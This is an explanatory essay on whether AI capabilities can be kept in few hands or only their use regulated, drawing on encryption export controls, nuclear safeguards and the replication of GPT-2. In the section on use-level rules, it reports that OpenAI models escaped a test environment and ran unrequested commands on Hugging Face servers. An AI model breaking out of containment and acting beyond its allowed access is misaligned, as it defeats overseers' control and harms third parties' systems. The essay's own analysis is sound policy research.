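# Controlling AI models or controlling their use: can non-proliferation work?

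## Controls on models, controls on use, and the argument between them

In AI policy, non-proliferation is the attempt to keep powerful AI capabilities in few hands. The term comes from nuclear diplomacy, where it means stopping more states and groups from acquiring nuclear weapons. For AI, it covers export controls on specialised chips, licences for building powerful models, and bans on publishing a model for anyone to download. The main alternative is to let the technology spread and regulate what people do with it. Governments have used both approaches, often at the same time, and politicians, companies and academics disagree about which works.

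Much of the disagreement stems from what a model is. An AI model is a mathematical function whose abilities depend on its weights, the numbers it learns in training. As Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* explains, an algorithm adjusts billions or trillions of these numbers until the system can predict and generate text. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and others can use the model only through the developer's app or API (application programming interface, which lets one program send requests to another). An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, run and modify. The hardware needed varies enormously. Semafor's *Kimi K3 threatens AI business models* (2026) put the price of the chips for running one very large open-weight model at several million dollars, while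 Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, points to compressed models that run on consumer machines.

The difference matters most when something goes wrong. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not withdraw gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model downloaded more than three million times a month, in the same way, because existing copies would keep working. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares the two cases and notes that anyone who holds a model's weights can also switch off filters that sit outside the model, or fine-tune it (train it a little further on new examples) until it stops refusing harmful requests, without the developer being able to see it.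 The same freedom lets independent researchers study models they could not otherwise access.

### Where a rule can act

A model-level control is a rule on building, holding, releasing or giving access to an AI model, regardless of how it is used. A use-level control is a rule on what people or organisations do with an AI system, or on the product in which a company deploys it. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides the sequence by which AI leads to harm into development, diffusion, use, initial harm and wider impact. A finer division helps with questions of enforcement, because different parties handle chips, training runs and weights.

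The sequence starts with model-level rules, which cover chips, training runs and weights. In October 2022 the US government restricted exports of AI chips to China, a measure that Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, count among the controls on inputs to AI. Lawmakers measure the size of a training run in training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) it takes. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and places extra duties on its provider. Such a figure, above which legal duties apply, is called a compute threshold. Once training ends, a rule can govern the weights. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, propose an international ban on releasing the weights of any model that matches an expert virologist.

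At the next stage, access through a service, both kinds of control apply, and the same company carries them out at the same point of access. A duty to check each customer against a list of sanctioned parties is a model-level control, because it determines who can use the model. If the company must also block requests for malware, that duty is a use-level control, because it restricts what customers do with the model. Access can also spread capabilities through distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on another model's outputs and so reproduces some of its abilities.

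The next stages after access are the product and the user's act, and the controls on both are use-level. Gomes notes that a company that deploys a modified model bears product liability under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive. Fraud is a crime whether or not the fraudster used a chatbot. The last stage is the harm. A government can require a power company to keep spare capacity and a plan for rapid repair, two of the measures that Bernardi and colleagues list against cyberattacks. Such a rule binds neither the developer of the model nor its user. It builds resilience, a society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm, whichever model caused it.

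Regulators look in this sequence for a chokepoint, a step that many actors must pass through but few control. Advanced chips come close because few companies can make them, while published weights do not because anyone can download them.

Real laws regulate more than one stage. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that the AI Act gives separate duties to those who provide a general-purpose model, those who build a system on top of it, and those who deploy the system. The line between model and system is not always clear. Google DeepMind's "model card" for Gemini 3 Pro, for example, describes safety filters that belong to the product, not the model. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) warns that an unclear line puts duties on the wrong party, makes two parties do the same work, or leaves a gap that nobody polices.

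Controls on models also include measures other than non-proliferation. In a July 2026 statement for Anthropic, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and rejected a ban on open weights. Mandatory tests are a control on models, but they need not reduce the number of people who have a model unless it fails.

### Releasing a model and deploying it

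Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher who co-wrote an influential paper on training language models, makes the most careful argument against controlling models themselves. His *What policy makers need to know about AI* (Howard, 2024) responds to SB 1047, a California bill that used the terms "release" and "deployment" without defining either. Howard defines release as making a model's weights and code available to others, and deployment as creating and running a system that uses them, such as ChatGPT. By then, OpenAI had deployed its best models for years while releasing hardly any.

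Howard argues that weights are a list of numbers, that running them produces more numbers, and that harm can occur only when someone connects the model to something such as a website, a mailing list or a laboratory. A deployed system, he says, has a definite purpose and an inspector can test it, whereas a bare model has no definite purpose and anyone can change its behaviour with little further training. His example is Qwen 2, a Chinese model whose answers on Taiwan and Xinjiang followed the Chinese government's line. Developers elsewhere fine-tuned it using about 0.03 per cent of the original training time, and the resulting model answered the same questions completely differently. Howard concludes that if developers had to show before release that nobody could use a model for harm, they could never release one. He would therefore regulate only deployment, including deployment inside the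 company that trained the model.

Release may still be the right time to apply a rule, even though a file on a disk harms nobody. Anyone who downloads the file can remove the filters and deploy it on a private machine, so nobody else may be able to see the deployment that Howard wants to regulate. He concedes something close to this when he writes that another developer could always remove the safeguards and that this kind of regulation can only define which behaviour is legal.

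A blunter version of this argument has spread among investors. Perault (2025), in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, written for the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, compares a model to a hammer, because the law punishes people who hurt someone with a hammer but has no special rules for making one. The firm has a stake in the startups he wants to spare from rules on development, but commercial interests are just as common on the other side, where sellers of closed models stand to gain if open ones disappear.

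### The case against non-proliferation

Howard's argument is about where a rule belongs. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) go further in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They argue that trying to limit the number of actors with powerful AI will fail and cause harm. The two Princeton computer scientists regard AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity, powerful but slow to change society. Their argument has five premises.

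1. The knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, because many organisations share their code, data and training methods.
2. The cost of training does not stop a rich company or a state, and better algorithms and cheaper hardware keep lowering it for everyone else.
3. Malicious actors can simply ignore a licensing requirement.
4. As capabilities become easier to obtain, a government that wants to keep its restrictions effective must adopt ever harsher measures.
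5. A society that relies on one barrier is brittle. If weights leak, or an adversary learns to train its own model, the barrier gives way, and reliance on it has drawn attention from defences closer to the harm.

They conclude that non-proliferation "is infeasible to enforce and leads to single points of failure". They see part of this risk as technical, because when many products depend on the same few models, an attacker who finds one flaw can exploit it in all of them, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. And if only a few companies know how to build the best models, only their employees have the deep access that safety research needs. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter signed by many companies, also warns of single points of failure, but concedes that released weights "are beyond the original developer's control".

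The two halves of that conclusion are in some tension. If nobody can enforce the policy, the world will not end up dependent on a few models, and the danger of dependence grows as enforcement succeeds. Both halves could still be true if law-abiding firms obey the restrictions, leaving fewer competitors in the market, while terrorists evade them. But that claim about who obeys needs evidence for each restriction.

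Narayanan and Kapoor want resilience in place of non-proliferation, by which they mean acting before harm occurs to limit the damage when it does. They sort the measures into four groups: protecting democratic institutions such as a free press; building up expertise and research; setting up specific defences such as early-warning systems, incident reporting and help for defenders who adopt AI; and promoting competition, including through open model releases. They would counter bioweapons by guarding dangerous materials and equipment, arguing that much of the information is already online.

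They call the first three groups "no regret" policies. For the fourth, they caution that open releases and wide availability help if AI is a normal technology, but might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. The disagreement over policy is therefore partly about the forecast that AI will be a normal technology. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply from May 2026, rejects that forecast and gives biological attack as its most concrete concern. It still allows that the conclusions about resilience can hold even if the forecast is wrong.

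The same month, the journalist Derek Thompson asked in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) whether AI was normal at all, and argued that its unforeseen dangers justified "extraordinary" regulation. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) responded by defining what makes an intervention extraordinary. It restricts activity because of harm that is anticipated but not yet demonstrated. It burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as the maker of a tool that a criminal might misuse. It bypasses ordinary lawmaking through emergency powers or executive orders. These are matters of degree, and a measure that combines more of them needs a stronger justification.

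By this standard, they consider chip export controls modest and voluntary testing before release milder still. They say such testing, done well, could give defenders time to prepare. They are alarmed by the controls that would come next. Nuclear controls could rely on a physical bottleneck, enriched uranium. AI has no such bottleneck, so a government that wanted to deny it to wrongdoers would have to restrict open weights, then API access, then decide which models and research anyone may publish. They ask advocates of restriction to say in advance where they would stop. If restriction yields only a few months, they add, the urgent task is to use those months to build resilience.

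The weakest point in their case is that resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, and they admit that the US federal government is bad at all of this. They also stress that resilience imposes no costs on AI companies, but someone has to pay for securing hospitals, schools and power grids. If problems with enforcement count against non-proliferation, then limited public budgets must also count against resilience.

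### The case for limiting who has the capability

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, want to keep powerful AI from terrorists and small rogue states, a narrower target than their critics tend to assume. They do not expect to keep it from China. Between great powers they rely on deterrence, with each threatening to sabotage the other's most destabilising projects. The intentions of terrorists and rogue states are harder to predict or influence, so they argue that governments must limit what these groups are capable of. The plan has three levers.

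Compute security means knowing where the high-end chips are. Sellers would apply for a licence that names the chips, the recipient and any planned transfer, and inspectors would compare the stock in data centres with the records. New firmware, the code closest to the hardware, would let a chip estimate its position from signal delays to within tens or hundreds of kilometres. The chip could then disable itself if it were in the wrong country. Proponents argue that the effort is worthwhile because training compute and benchmark performance are over 95 per cent correlated.

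Information security means protecting the weights from hackers and insiders. They deliberately settle for less than complete protection. A company can hope to keep out a well-resourced terrorist group, but keeping out a superpower is "implausible", and trying would drive away the many foreign researchers American laboratories depend on. They think public release of dangerous weights is possibly a far greater threat than theft by a rival state, which is why they have a red line on virologist models.

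The remaining lever, which they call AI security, is a set of safeguards in and around the AI itself: training it to refuse, filtering requests and answers, and checking customers' identities so that a virologist with a legitimate need can get more help than an anonymous user. They want mandatory government tests of these safeguards, but doubt that licensing suits a technology that changes so much. They suggest that developers be presumed to share liability when someone uses their AI to cause grave harm.

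This plan avoids several of Narayanan and Kapoor's objections. Its duties fall on chip sellers and laboratories, so it does not rely on terrorists applying for licences, and it does not depend on shutting out rich states. The plan is more vulnerable to a fall in the compute needed for a given level of ability. The correlation with compute is a comparison between models and cannot be used to predict how much compute that ability will take in five years. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) argues that returns to scale diminish, so the lead of very large models over modest ones shrinks and limits on total compute may not keep frontier abilities scarce. A group that downloads finished weights does not need a training run. Safeguards that survived release would help a good deal. Casper and colleagues report that filtering the training data can substantially reduce a model's knowledge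 of dangerous biology, although one attempt on gpt-oss proved ineffective. They also say that no safeguard withstands enough fine-tuning.

The plan also rests on an objection to use-level rules in general. Someone who intends mass murder has already accepted the heaviest penalty there is, so an extra offence of misusing software would not deter them. Courts also could do little to compensate for a pandemic, whereas they can order compensation for fraud. In his statement for Anthropic, Amodei worries that capable models could quickly turn viruses into weapons with widely available materials, while defence would take years in the best case. He presents this as a question for tests to settle. He also notes that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese open-weight models would not reduce the danger, since the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

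The objection is strong against penalties but weaker against resilience, because a locked cabinet or a refused order for DNA stops a determined killer whether or not he fears punishment. Under a reasonable test from Anderljung and Hazell, restricting an AI capability is warranted when other interventions are insufficient, the potential harm is high, and there is a targeted way to do it. How much harm the downstream barriers can prevent is then a factual question, and the answer for toxins may differ from the answer for phishing emails.

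Use-level rules also face a difficulty when the model itself is the source of danger, because they assume a user who does something wrong. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and run commands on the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, without any customer asking for this. Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, a commentary on the policy site Truth on the Market, takes the episode as a reason to secure the laboratories before restricting anyone else. The episode is also a problem for non-proliferation, because the weights were already held by one of the few well-funded developers that the policy favours. The rule that fits this case is a duty to contain and test models during development. Howard's proposal would apply because it covers internal deployment, whereas a law limited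 to customers and products would not.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

Critics say that non-proliferation cannot be enforced, does not last, and requires giving up too much. They often make these claims together, but any one can be true while the others are false.

The success of enforcement depends on how many people obey the controls and how many violators are caught. Gomes cites a network that used false shipping papers to smuggle at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, before the US Department of Justice broke it up. The case shows that people evaded the controls and that investigators could find them. But one prosecution is not enough to judge the controls, because it does not reveal what share of the restricted chips got through.

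How long a restriction works is a separate question, because even if everyone it covers obeys it, it can lose its effect when somebody else builds the same thing. The usual measure is the capability lag, the time it takes an open-weight model to match a closed model's level of ability. A restriction can still be useful when the lag is short. Its defenders want an adaptation buffer, the time between a capability first appearing and becoming widely available, in which others can build defences. Even Stout, who wants to abandon the present export controls, accepts that such measures can gain time, and says their value depends on how the United States uses it. Six months might be plenty of time to repair a piece of software but far too little to develop a vaccine.

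A restriction might hold for a decade and still do more harm than good by blocking research, raising prices or giving governments powers they later abuse. Anderljung and Hazell describe a Misuse-Use Tradeoff, which is unfavourable when a restriction reduces legitimate use more than it reduces misuse.

In a study that Stout cites, Ernest Liu and colleagues examined a 2007 US export rule aimed at China and found that imports of the targeted goods fell in the short term, so enforcement worked to that extent. But the affected Chinese firms and their suppliers also spent more on research and filed more patents in the controlled technologies. This suggests that such a rule may not stay effective for long, and it adds to the rule's drawbacks for the country that imposed it.

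The three affect one another, since a government can often enforce controls more strictly if it accepts more serious drawbacks. Howard (2023) argues in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* that complete control would require surveillance of personal computers, because people can link ordinary machines over the internet to train a model. This is a good argument against seeking complete control, but a government that only wanted to delay most actors for a while could use much weaker controls.

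### Four questions for each case

Whether a control can work depends on its details, and four questions bring them out.

A government can enforce a rule on a dozen chip makers and laboratories far more easily than a rule on everyone with a computer. The choice of whom to regulate also depends on what each party knows. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that no single party has all the relevant information, because developers know a model's weaknesses but not how people will use it, while users know their own purposes but may not know the weaknesses.

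Authorities can observe chip shipments and a company can log the use of its service, but a copied model file leaves little trace. Restriction can make use harder to observe. Gomes argues that, without a supervised alternative, it drives users from auditable channels to smuggled hardware, offshore providers and private copies.

A restriction holds until the people it targets can get an equivalent capability another way. That period is meaningful only when compared with the time defenders need.

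Controls reduce research and competition and cost money to enforce, and much of this burden may fall on people who were never going to misuse a model.

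## Encryption software and nuclear material: two earlier attempts at control

The US government tried to slow the spread of strong encryption abroad. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. By the 1990s much of it was software, which people can copy as easily as model weights. Nuclear material, by contrast, cannot be copied, so a thief who takes plutonium leaves the owner with less of it.

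### Encryption as a munition

After the Second World War, nearly all buyers of encryption equipment were governments, and US law classed it as a munition. A company needed a State Department licence for the particular product and customer to sell it abroad. The department took advice from the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, and could refuse a licence even if the customer was likely to find something similar elsewhere.

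*The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2000) describes how the US government responded when researchers at IBM and in universities made strong encryption methods public in the 1970s. The NSA hoped that a committee of the American Council on Education would recommend legal limits on such research, but the committee proposed only that authors submit their papers voluntarily. Officials could not control the knowledge, so they used export rules to influence which products companies sold.

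The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a study Congress requested, identifies two aims of the export controls. One was to delay the spread of strong encryption, since senior intelligence officials accepted that they would be able to read less foreign traffic in the long run. The other was to make companies show the government their products before exporting them. The length of the delay is therefore a fairer measure of the policy than whether it stopped the spread permanently.

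The best-known rule limited the length of the key. A key of n bits has 2^n possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work of trying them all. In 1992 the NSA, the Commerce Department and the software company RSA Data Security agreed on quick approval for products with keys of up to 40 bits, or about 1.1 trillion possible values. A personal computer of the time could crack such a key in about a month. The government's own standard for unclassified data, DES, used 56 bits, which made the search 65,536 times as long.

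Enforcement was simple when a company cooperated. The State Department gave the company a random key and some test data, then compared the encrypted result with the correct answer. But the department could only test products that someone had submitted.

### A program, a book and a lawsuit

Philip Zimmermann, a programmer new to cryptography, wrote PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), a program that encrypted e-mail with keys far longer than the export rules allowed. In June 1991 somebody posted it to Usenet, a network of online discussion groups. Zimmermann later said in a court declaration that he had given the program away so that it would spread widely before it became illegal to use.

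Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann under arms-export law, while he maintained that he had not put PGP on the internet. They dropped the case in January 1996 and declined to say why, according to IEEE Cipher's *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation* (1996). The prosecutor William Keane told the Wall Street Journal, in a remark that McCullagh (1996) copied to a mailing list, "I caution people against concluding the Internet is now free for export." A conviction could have deterred other programmers, but it could not have recalled the copies already distributed.

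In 1995 MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book, in a typeface that scanners read easily so that buyers could turn it back into software. The government did not challenge the publication. The Irish Times' *Publish and be scanned* reported that two years later activists bought a newer version in print, 12 volumes and 6,000 pages, and took it to Norway to scan. They went to this trouble, which included proofreading the scans, to make a copy they could call lawful, because the export rules exempted printed code but required a licence for the same text on a floppy disk. By August 1997 the code was on a University of Oslo website. According to IEEE Cipher's *PGP 5.0 Source Code Exported*, a Dutch site had already posted it without claiming that the export was legal.

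Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, challenged the rules in court. He had noticed that they covered encryption but not one-way hash functions, which are common tools that condense data into a short code that nobody can turn back into the original. He wrote Snuffle, a program of under four printed pages that turned such a function into an encryption system. The State Department told him that he needed a licence to publish the code and, at first, the academic paper about it. The rules treated posting code where foreigners could download it as an export. A similar question later arose about whether access to an AI model is an export.

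A federal district court ruled for Bernstein, and the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit upheld that ruling in May 1999 (*Bernstein v. USDOJ*). The majority held that source code is expression, because programmers write it for people to read as well as for machines. It found the licensing scheme to be an unconstitutional restraint on speech before publication, because officials could refuse a licence on the vague ground of national security or foreign policy, they faced no deadline once a case went to the President, and no court could review their decision. This reasoning left room for a licensing scheme with clear criteria, firm deadlines and judicial review.

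The ruling never became settled law. The court withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case, and the government loosened the rules before the rehearing. In April 2000 the court sent the case back to the district court, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. The argument also applies poorly to model weights. Weights are billions of numbers that nobody reads to follow an idea, so they are closer to object code, the machine-readable form of a program, on which the judges expressed no opinion.

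### From 40 bits to any length

The government relaxed its export controls in stages. In 1996 President Clinton moved control of most encryption from the State Department to the Commerce Department. During 1997 and 1998 companies could export DES products more freely if they promised to develop "key recovery", a way for the authorities to obtain a user's key. In September 1998 the government eased exports of 56-bit products generally, but by then many customers wanted 128-bit encryption.

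The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) largely ended the limits on key length. From 14 January 2000, companies could sell encryption of any strength to private customers abroad after a technical review, except in seven states that the US government listed as supporters of terrorism. Developers of open-source encryption only had to email the bureau the code or its web address. Posting the code for anyone to download no longer counted as knowingly making a prohibited export.

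Some controls remained. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Implements Updated Encryption Export Policy* (2000) explains that companies could sell widely available "retail" encryption products to almost anyone but still needed a licence to sell other encryption to foreign governments. Officials thus kept controls on sales by a known company to a known customer.

Diffie and Landau attribute the retreat to several pressures. Online commerce needed encryption, a bill to relax the controls had passed five committees of Congress, and the armed forces wanted to buy secure software off the shelf. Open-source development also undermined a policy designed for finished products from identifiable manufacturers. If an open-source operating system was exported from the United States without encryption, programmers abroad could add it. Fine-tuning can similarly undo the safeguards of an open-weight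 model.

### What the controls achieved and what they left behind

The controls did slow the use of encryption. The National Research Council found a "nontrivial" effect and attributed it to the market, since more than half of the world's sales of information technology came from the United States and few foreign companies offered software with encryption built in. By March 1996 the company Trusted Information Systems had counted 1,181 encryption products worldwide, but most people did not bother with a separate security program. Some of the foreign products were also poor, including a British program that accepted a key of a single character.

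The council was cautious about attributing all of this to the export rules, because Americans rarely used encryption either. But Diffie and Landau argue that the rules also weakened encryption in products sold in the United States. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad, and making two versions of a product was expensive, so it tended to sell the weaker one everywhere. If they are right, the controls were partly responsible for low use in the United States.

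The controls did much less against determined users. Major powers wrote their own encryption, and the council estimated that hundreds of thousands of people had the skill to download a program from the internet. An intelligence agency can still gain from such a policy, because it benefits whenever ordinary users leave messages unprotected. A policy against AI-assisted terrorism has a harder task, because it fails at its main purpose if it restrains millions of casual users but misses the few people who intend mass murder.

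Diffie and Landau conclude that the policy succeeded for forty of its fifty years. But for much of those forty years, the United States dominated the world economy and encryption was a specialised military product. The council noted that governments can control encryption hardware much as they control other munitions, whereas one copy of a program taken abroad is enough to make any number of others. The policy's last decade is the better guide to controlling copyable code, and even then the controls slowed mass-market use for several years.

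Weakened encryption remained in use after the export rules ended. In the 1990s the designers of the protocols that protect web traffic included "export-grade" modes to satisfy the US limits. One such mode limited Diffie-Hellman key exchange, a method by which two computers agree on a secret key, to 512-bit numbers. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, the paper that describes the Logjam attack, reports a March 2015 scan in which 8.4 per cent of the secure sites among the million most popular still supported this mode.

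Modern browsers did not request the weak mode, but an attacker between browser and website could alter the browser's opening messages so that the site used it without the browser detecting the change. The researchers spent a week on preparatory calculations for each of the two most common 512-bit primes, after which they could break the key exchange of a single connection in about 70 seconds. Browser makers responded by rejecting such short primes, fifteen years after the government had given up the policy, which had never targeted most of the people at risk.

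The council judged that the advantages of wider encryption outweighed the disadvantages. But encryption mainly protects its users, and the government's biggest loss was in intelligence gathering. The same judgement need not hold for a model that can help someone design a pathogen.

### Material that inspectors can count

Nuclear controls start from the fact that a bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Less than 1 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and raising that share to weapons grade takes a large industrial plant. Plutonium is made in reactors, and a state must then separate it chemically from intensely radioactive fuel.

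The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) bases its inspections on accounting. Governments declare how much nuclear material they hold, and inspectors check the records against their own measurements. Seals and cameras help them detect removals between visits, and swabs can reveal traces of undeclared work. They use a threshold called the "significant quantity", roughly the amount at which they can no longer rule out that someone could make a bomb. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium or, for highly enriched uranium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235. Inspectors can investigate a shortfall in nuclear material, but a stocktake would not reveal that someone had copied an AI model.

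This regime has required decades of diplomacy, continuing investment and even military confrontation, as Kapoor and Narayanan note in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. But the regime has helped to keep the number of nuclear powers low for more than half a century, far longer than anyone expects an AI restriction to last. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that fifteen to twenty-five states might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and only nine have them today. Inspections are only part of the explanation, since alliances also gave many governments a reason to do without a bomb. The regime also did not stop North Korea, which joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, announced its withdrawal and later tested a bomb.

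### Where AI falls between them

Several AI leaders, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, have proposed an agency modelled on the IAEA. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, a 2025 guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that the comparison is misleading. Nuclear technology has few uses, the most important of which is a weapon, while AI has civilian uses in every sector. A first atomic bomb also transforms a state's position immediately, whereas AI usually brings advantages gradually.

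The commentary's central objection is that an export cartel, as it describes the nuclear regime, works only if its members control something that nobody else can do without. Computing power is the nearest equivalent in AI. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates production of the most advanced chips and relies on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. But smuggling and better algorithms weaken export controls, and the commentary expects Chinese companies to catch up in time. It concludes that the controls can delay the spread of the technology but not prevent it. It recommends standards bodies and sector regulators, such as those for aviation and medicines, as better models.

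Supporters of controls can reasonably reply that a large training run is harder to hide than the writing of PGP, which needed only a programmer and a home computer. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, draws up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them can draw 70 megawatts, not counting cooling. That takes a large building and a substantial grid connection, which satellites and power companies can detect.

This reply shows that governments could find the sites where companies train the largest models, but not that they could tell whether a company is using the chips there to train a model or to answer customers' questions, since the same data centre can do both. To find out, inspectors would need access to the operator's records or to the chips themselves.

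The physical advantage also ends once a model is trained. At one byte per weight, a model with a trillion weights takes up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Running a model that size still takes expensive hardware, so a thief or downloader needs more resources than a PGP user did, but far fewer than the original developer. The National Research Council's 1996 distinction between hardware and software therefore fits AI well, since chips are more like munitions and weights are more like PGP.

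Encryption would become the better comparison for AI as a whole if small groups could train dangerous models on ordinary computers, or if developers routinely published the weights of such models and people could run them on cheap machines. In either case, a government would have to track down many copies, with few large sites to monitor.

For the nuclear comparison to fit better, dangerous abilities would have to keep requiring vast numbers of chips that only a few companies could make, and developers would have to keep the finished weights secret. Governments would also need to agree on the danger, as most did about nuclear weapons. A breakthrough that gave its first owner a lasting lead would strengthen the comparison, as AI Frontiers concedes, because possession itself would then be decisive. Even then, no minimum is known for the computing power needed for a given level of AI ability,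 whereas physics sets a rough minimum for the plutonium in a bomb.

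## GPT-2: what falling training costs do to a withheld model

Public records show how far the cost of building an equivalent of one AI model, GPT-2, has fallen. OpenAI, then a little-known research laboratory, announced the language model in February 2019 and declined to publish it. Other people soon rebuilt it, and by 2026 the computing for an equivalent model cost about a six-hundredth of the original price.

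### Four releases in nine months

OpenAI trained GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion weights, to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from eight million web pages. Given an opening sentence, it could continue for a page or more in coherent English, although getting a good sample took a few tries and the model sometimes described fires burning under water. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI warned that people could use such a model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online and automate spam. It therefore published only a much smaller version and withheld the full model's weights, the training data and the training code.

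No law required OpenAI to withhold GPT-2, and the decision bound nobody outside the company. OpenAI did not expect to keep the capability to itself, and it acknowledged when it announced the decision that other researchers could reproduce its results. It hoped to create an adaptation buffer, in which fewer researchers would do so at first and the field would have more time to discuss the implications.

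In May 2019 OpenAI adopted an approach it called staged release. It published a version of GPT-2 with 345 million weights that month, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November. Research partners, including Cornell University and a centre on terrorism at the Middlebury Institute, examined the larger versions before the public could. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's full report on the episode, describes the pauses between releases as time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew.

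OpenAI also had to consider how soon someone else would publish an equivalent model. By August, it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and nobody had yet released a full-size version. Hugging Face had decided against releasing one. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington were holding back the largest versions of Grover, a similar model. Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, had promised in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* to publish his own replica on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to, but July passed without a release. The people OpenAI could find and persuade held back, but it had no way to find the others, and it was often unsure whom to ask even at organisations it knew about.

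### Two students and $50,000 of computing

The restraint ended that same month, when Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen put online the weights of a model of the same size that they had trained. Both were master's students at Brown University who had never worked on language models before. In *OpenGPT-2*, they and their colleagues described adapting the published code for Grover and barely changing its settings. They collected training data by OpenAI's method, taking web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, then removing duplicates, very short pages and anything not in English. Their model predicted most of the standard test texts about as well as OpenAI's did.

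The computing would have cost about $50,000 at cloud prices, but Google donated it. The students argued that OpenAI's strategy depended on the model being hard to replicate, and that if they could replicate it, an "overwhelming number" of others could too. They also thought publication would help defenders, because language models were then the best tool for detecting text written by other language models.

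Withholding the training data unintentionally helped popularize a substitute, OpenWebText, which the students published. In February 2023 people downloaded it about 1.2 million times, more than any other dataset on Hugging Face. According to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023), Gokaslan believes it became an industry standard because OpenAI never released the original.

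When OpenAI published the full model in November, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". This is weak evidence that withholding the model had worked, because anyone could have downloaded the Brown replica since August. More likely, spammers and propagandists had little use for text of this quality. OpenAI expected more misuse once such models became more reliable, and admitted that it could not know of every threat.

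Researchers did learn more about the model during the delay. The Middlebury researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, jihadist, Marxist and anarchist texts and showed that it could then generate propaganda for each ideology. Cornell's survey found that readers gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the version half its size, which made OpenAI more willing to release the full model. But after nine months there was still no working defence. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95 per cent of the full model's output, and the company had said in August that a deployed detector would probably need at least 99.9 per cent accuracy.

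Opinions at the time were mixed. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the intent but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, replied in effect that the field needed practice because it had no historical examples of how to handle dangerous research. The practice put little burden on outsiders, who waited nine months at most for a model that turned out to do little harm.

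### From $43,000 to $73

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who helped found OpenAI, has spent years trying to retrain GPT-2 for less than $100. He estimates that OpenAI originally used 32 of Google's TPU v3 devices for 168 hours at about $8 an hour each, which comes to $43,008. In January 2026, in *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100*, he reported training a slightly better model in 3.04 hours on a single machine with eight Nvidia H100 chips. At $24 an hour for the machine, that cost $73. He judges whether a model matches GPT-2 by its score on CORE, an average over 22 tests of knowledge and reasoning.

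If the price fell by the same factor r every year for seven years, then

r = (43,000 / 73)^(1/7) ≈ 589^(1/7) ≈ 2.5

so each year the run cost about 40 per cent of what it had cost the year before.

The price has fallen further since. By 5 February, the fastest run on the public *Time-to-GPT-2 Leaderboard* of Karpathy's nanochat project took 2.76 hours. RepoPilot, a site that summarises software projects, lists a run of 1.65 hours on 14 March 2026. At the same hourly rate, that run would cost about $40, which raises the yearly factor to about 2.7. Some of the labour is now automated. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, counted four recent records credited to AI agents in a related contest to train a small language model as fast as possible.

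Karpathy attributes the savings to better chips, software, algorithms and data, without giving shares. Gundlach (2026), in *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, roughly divides the savings up to 2024, when Karpathy replicated GPT-2 for $672. An H100 gave about ten times as much peak computing per dollar as the older Google device. The 2024 run also needed about a third as many operations, because the text was cleaner and Karpathy trained on it once, whereas OpenAI had apparently gone through its text about ten times. Gundlach attributes the remaining factor of a little over two mainly to software that keeps the chips busier. He warns that his inputs could easily be wrong by a factor of four, so the software share might be close to nothing or fairly large.

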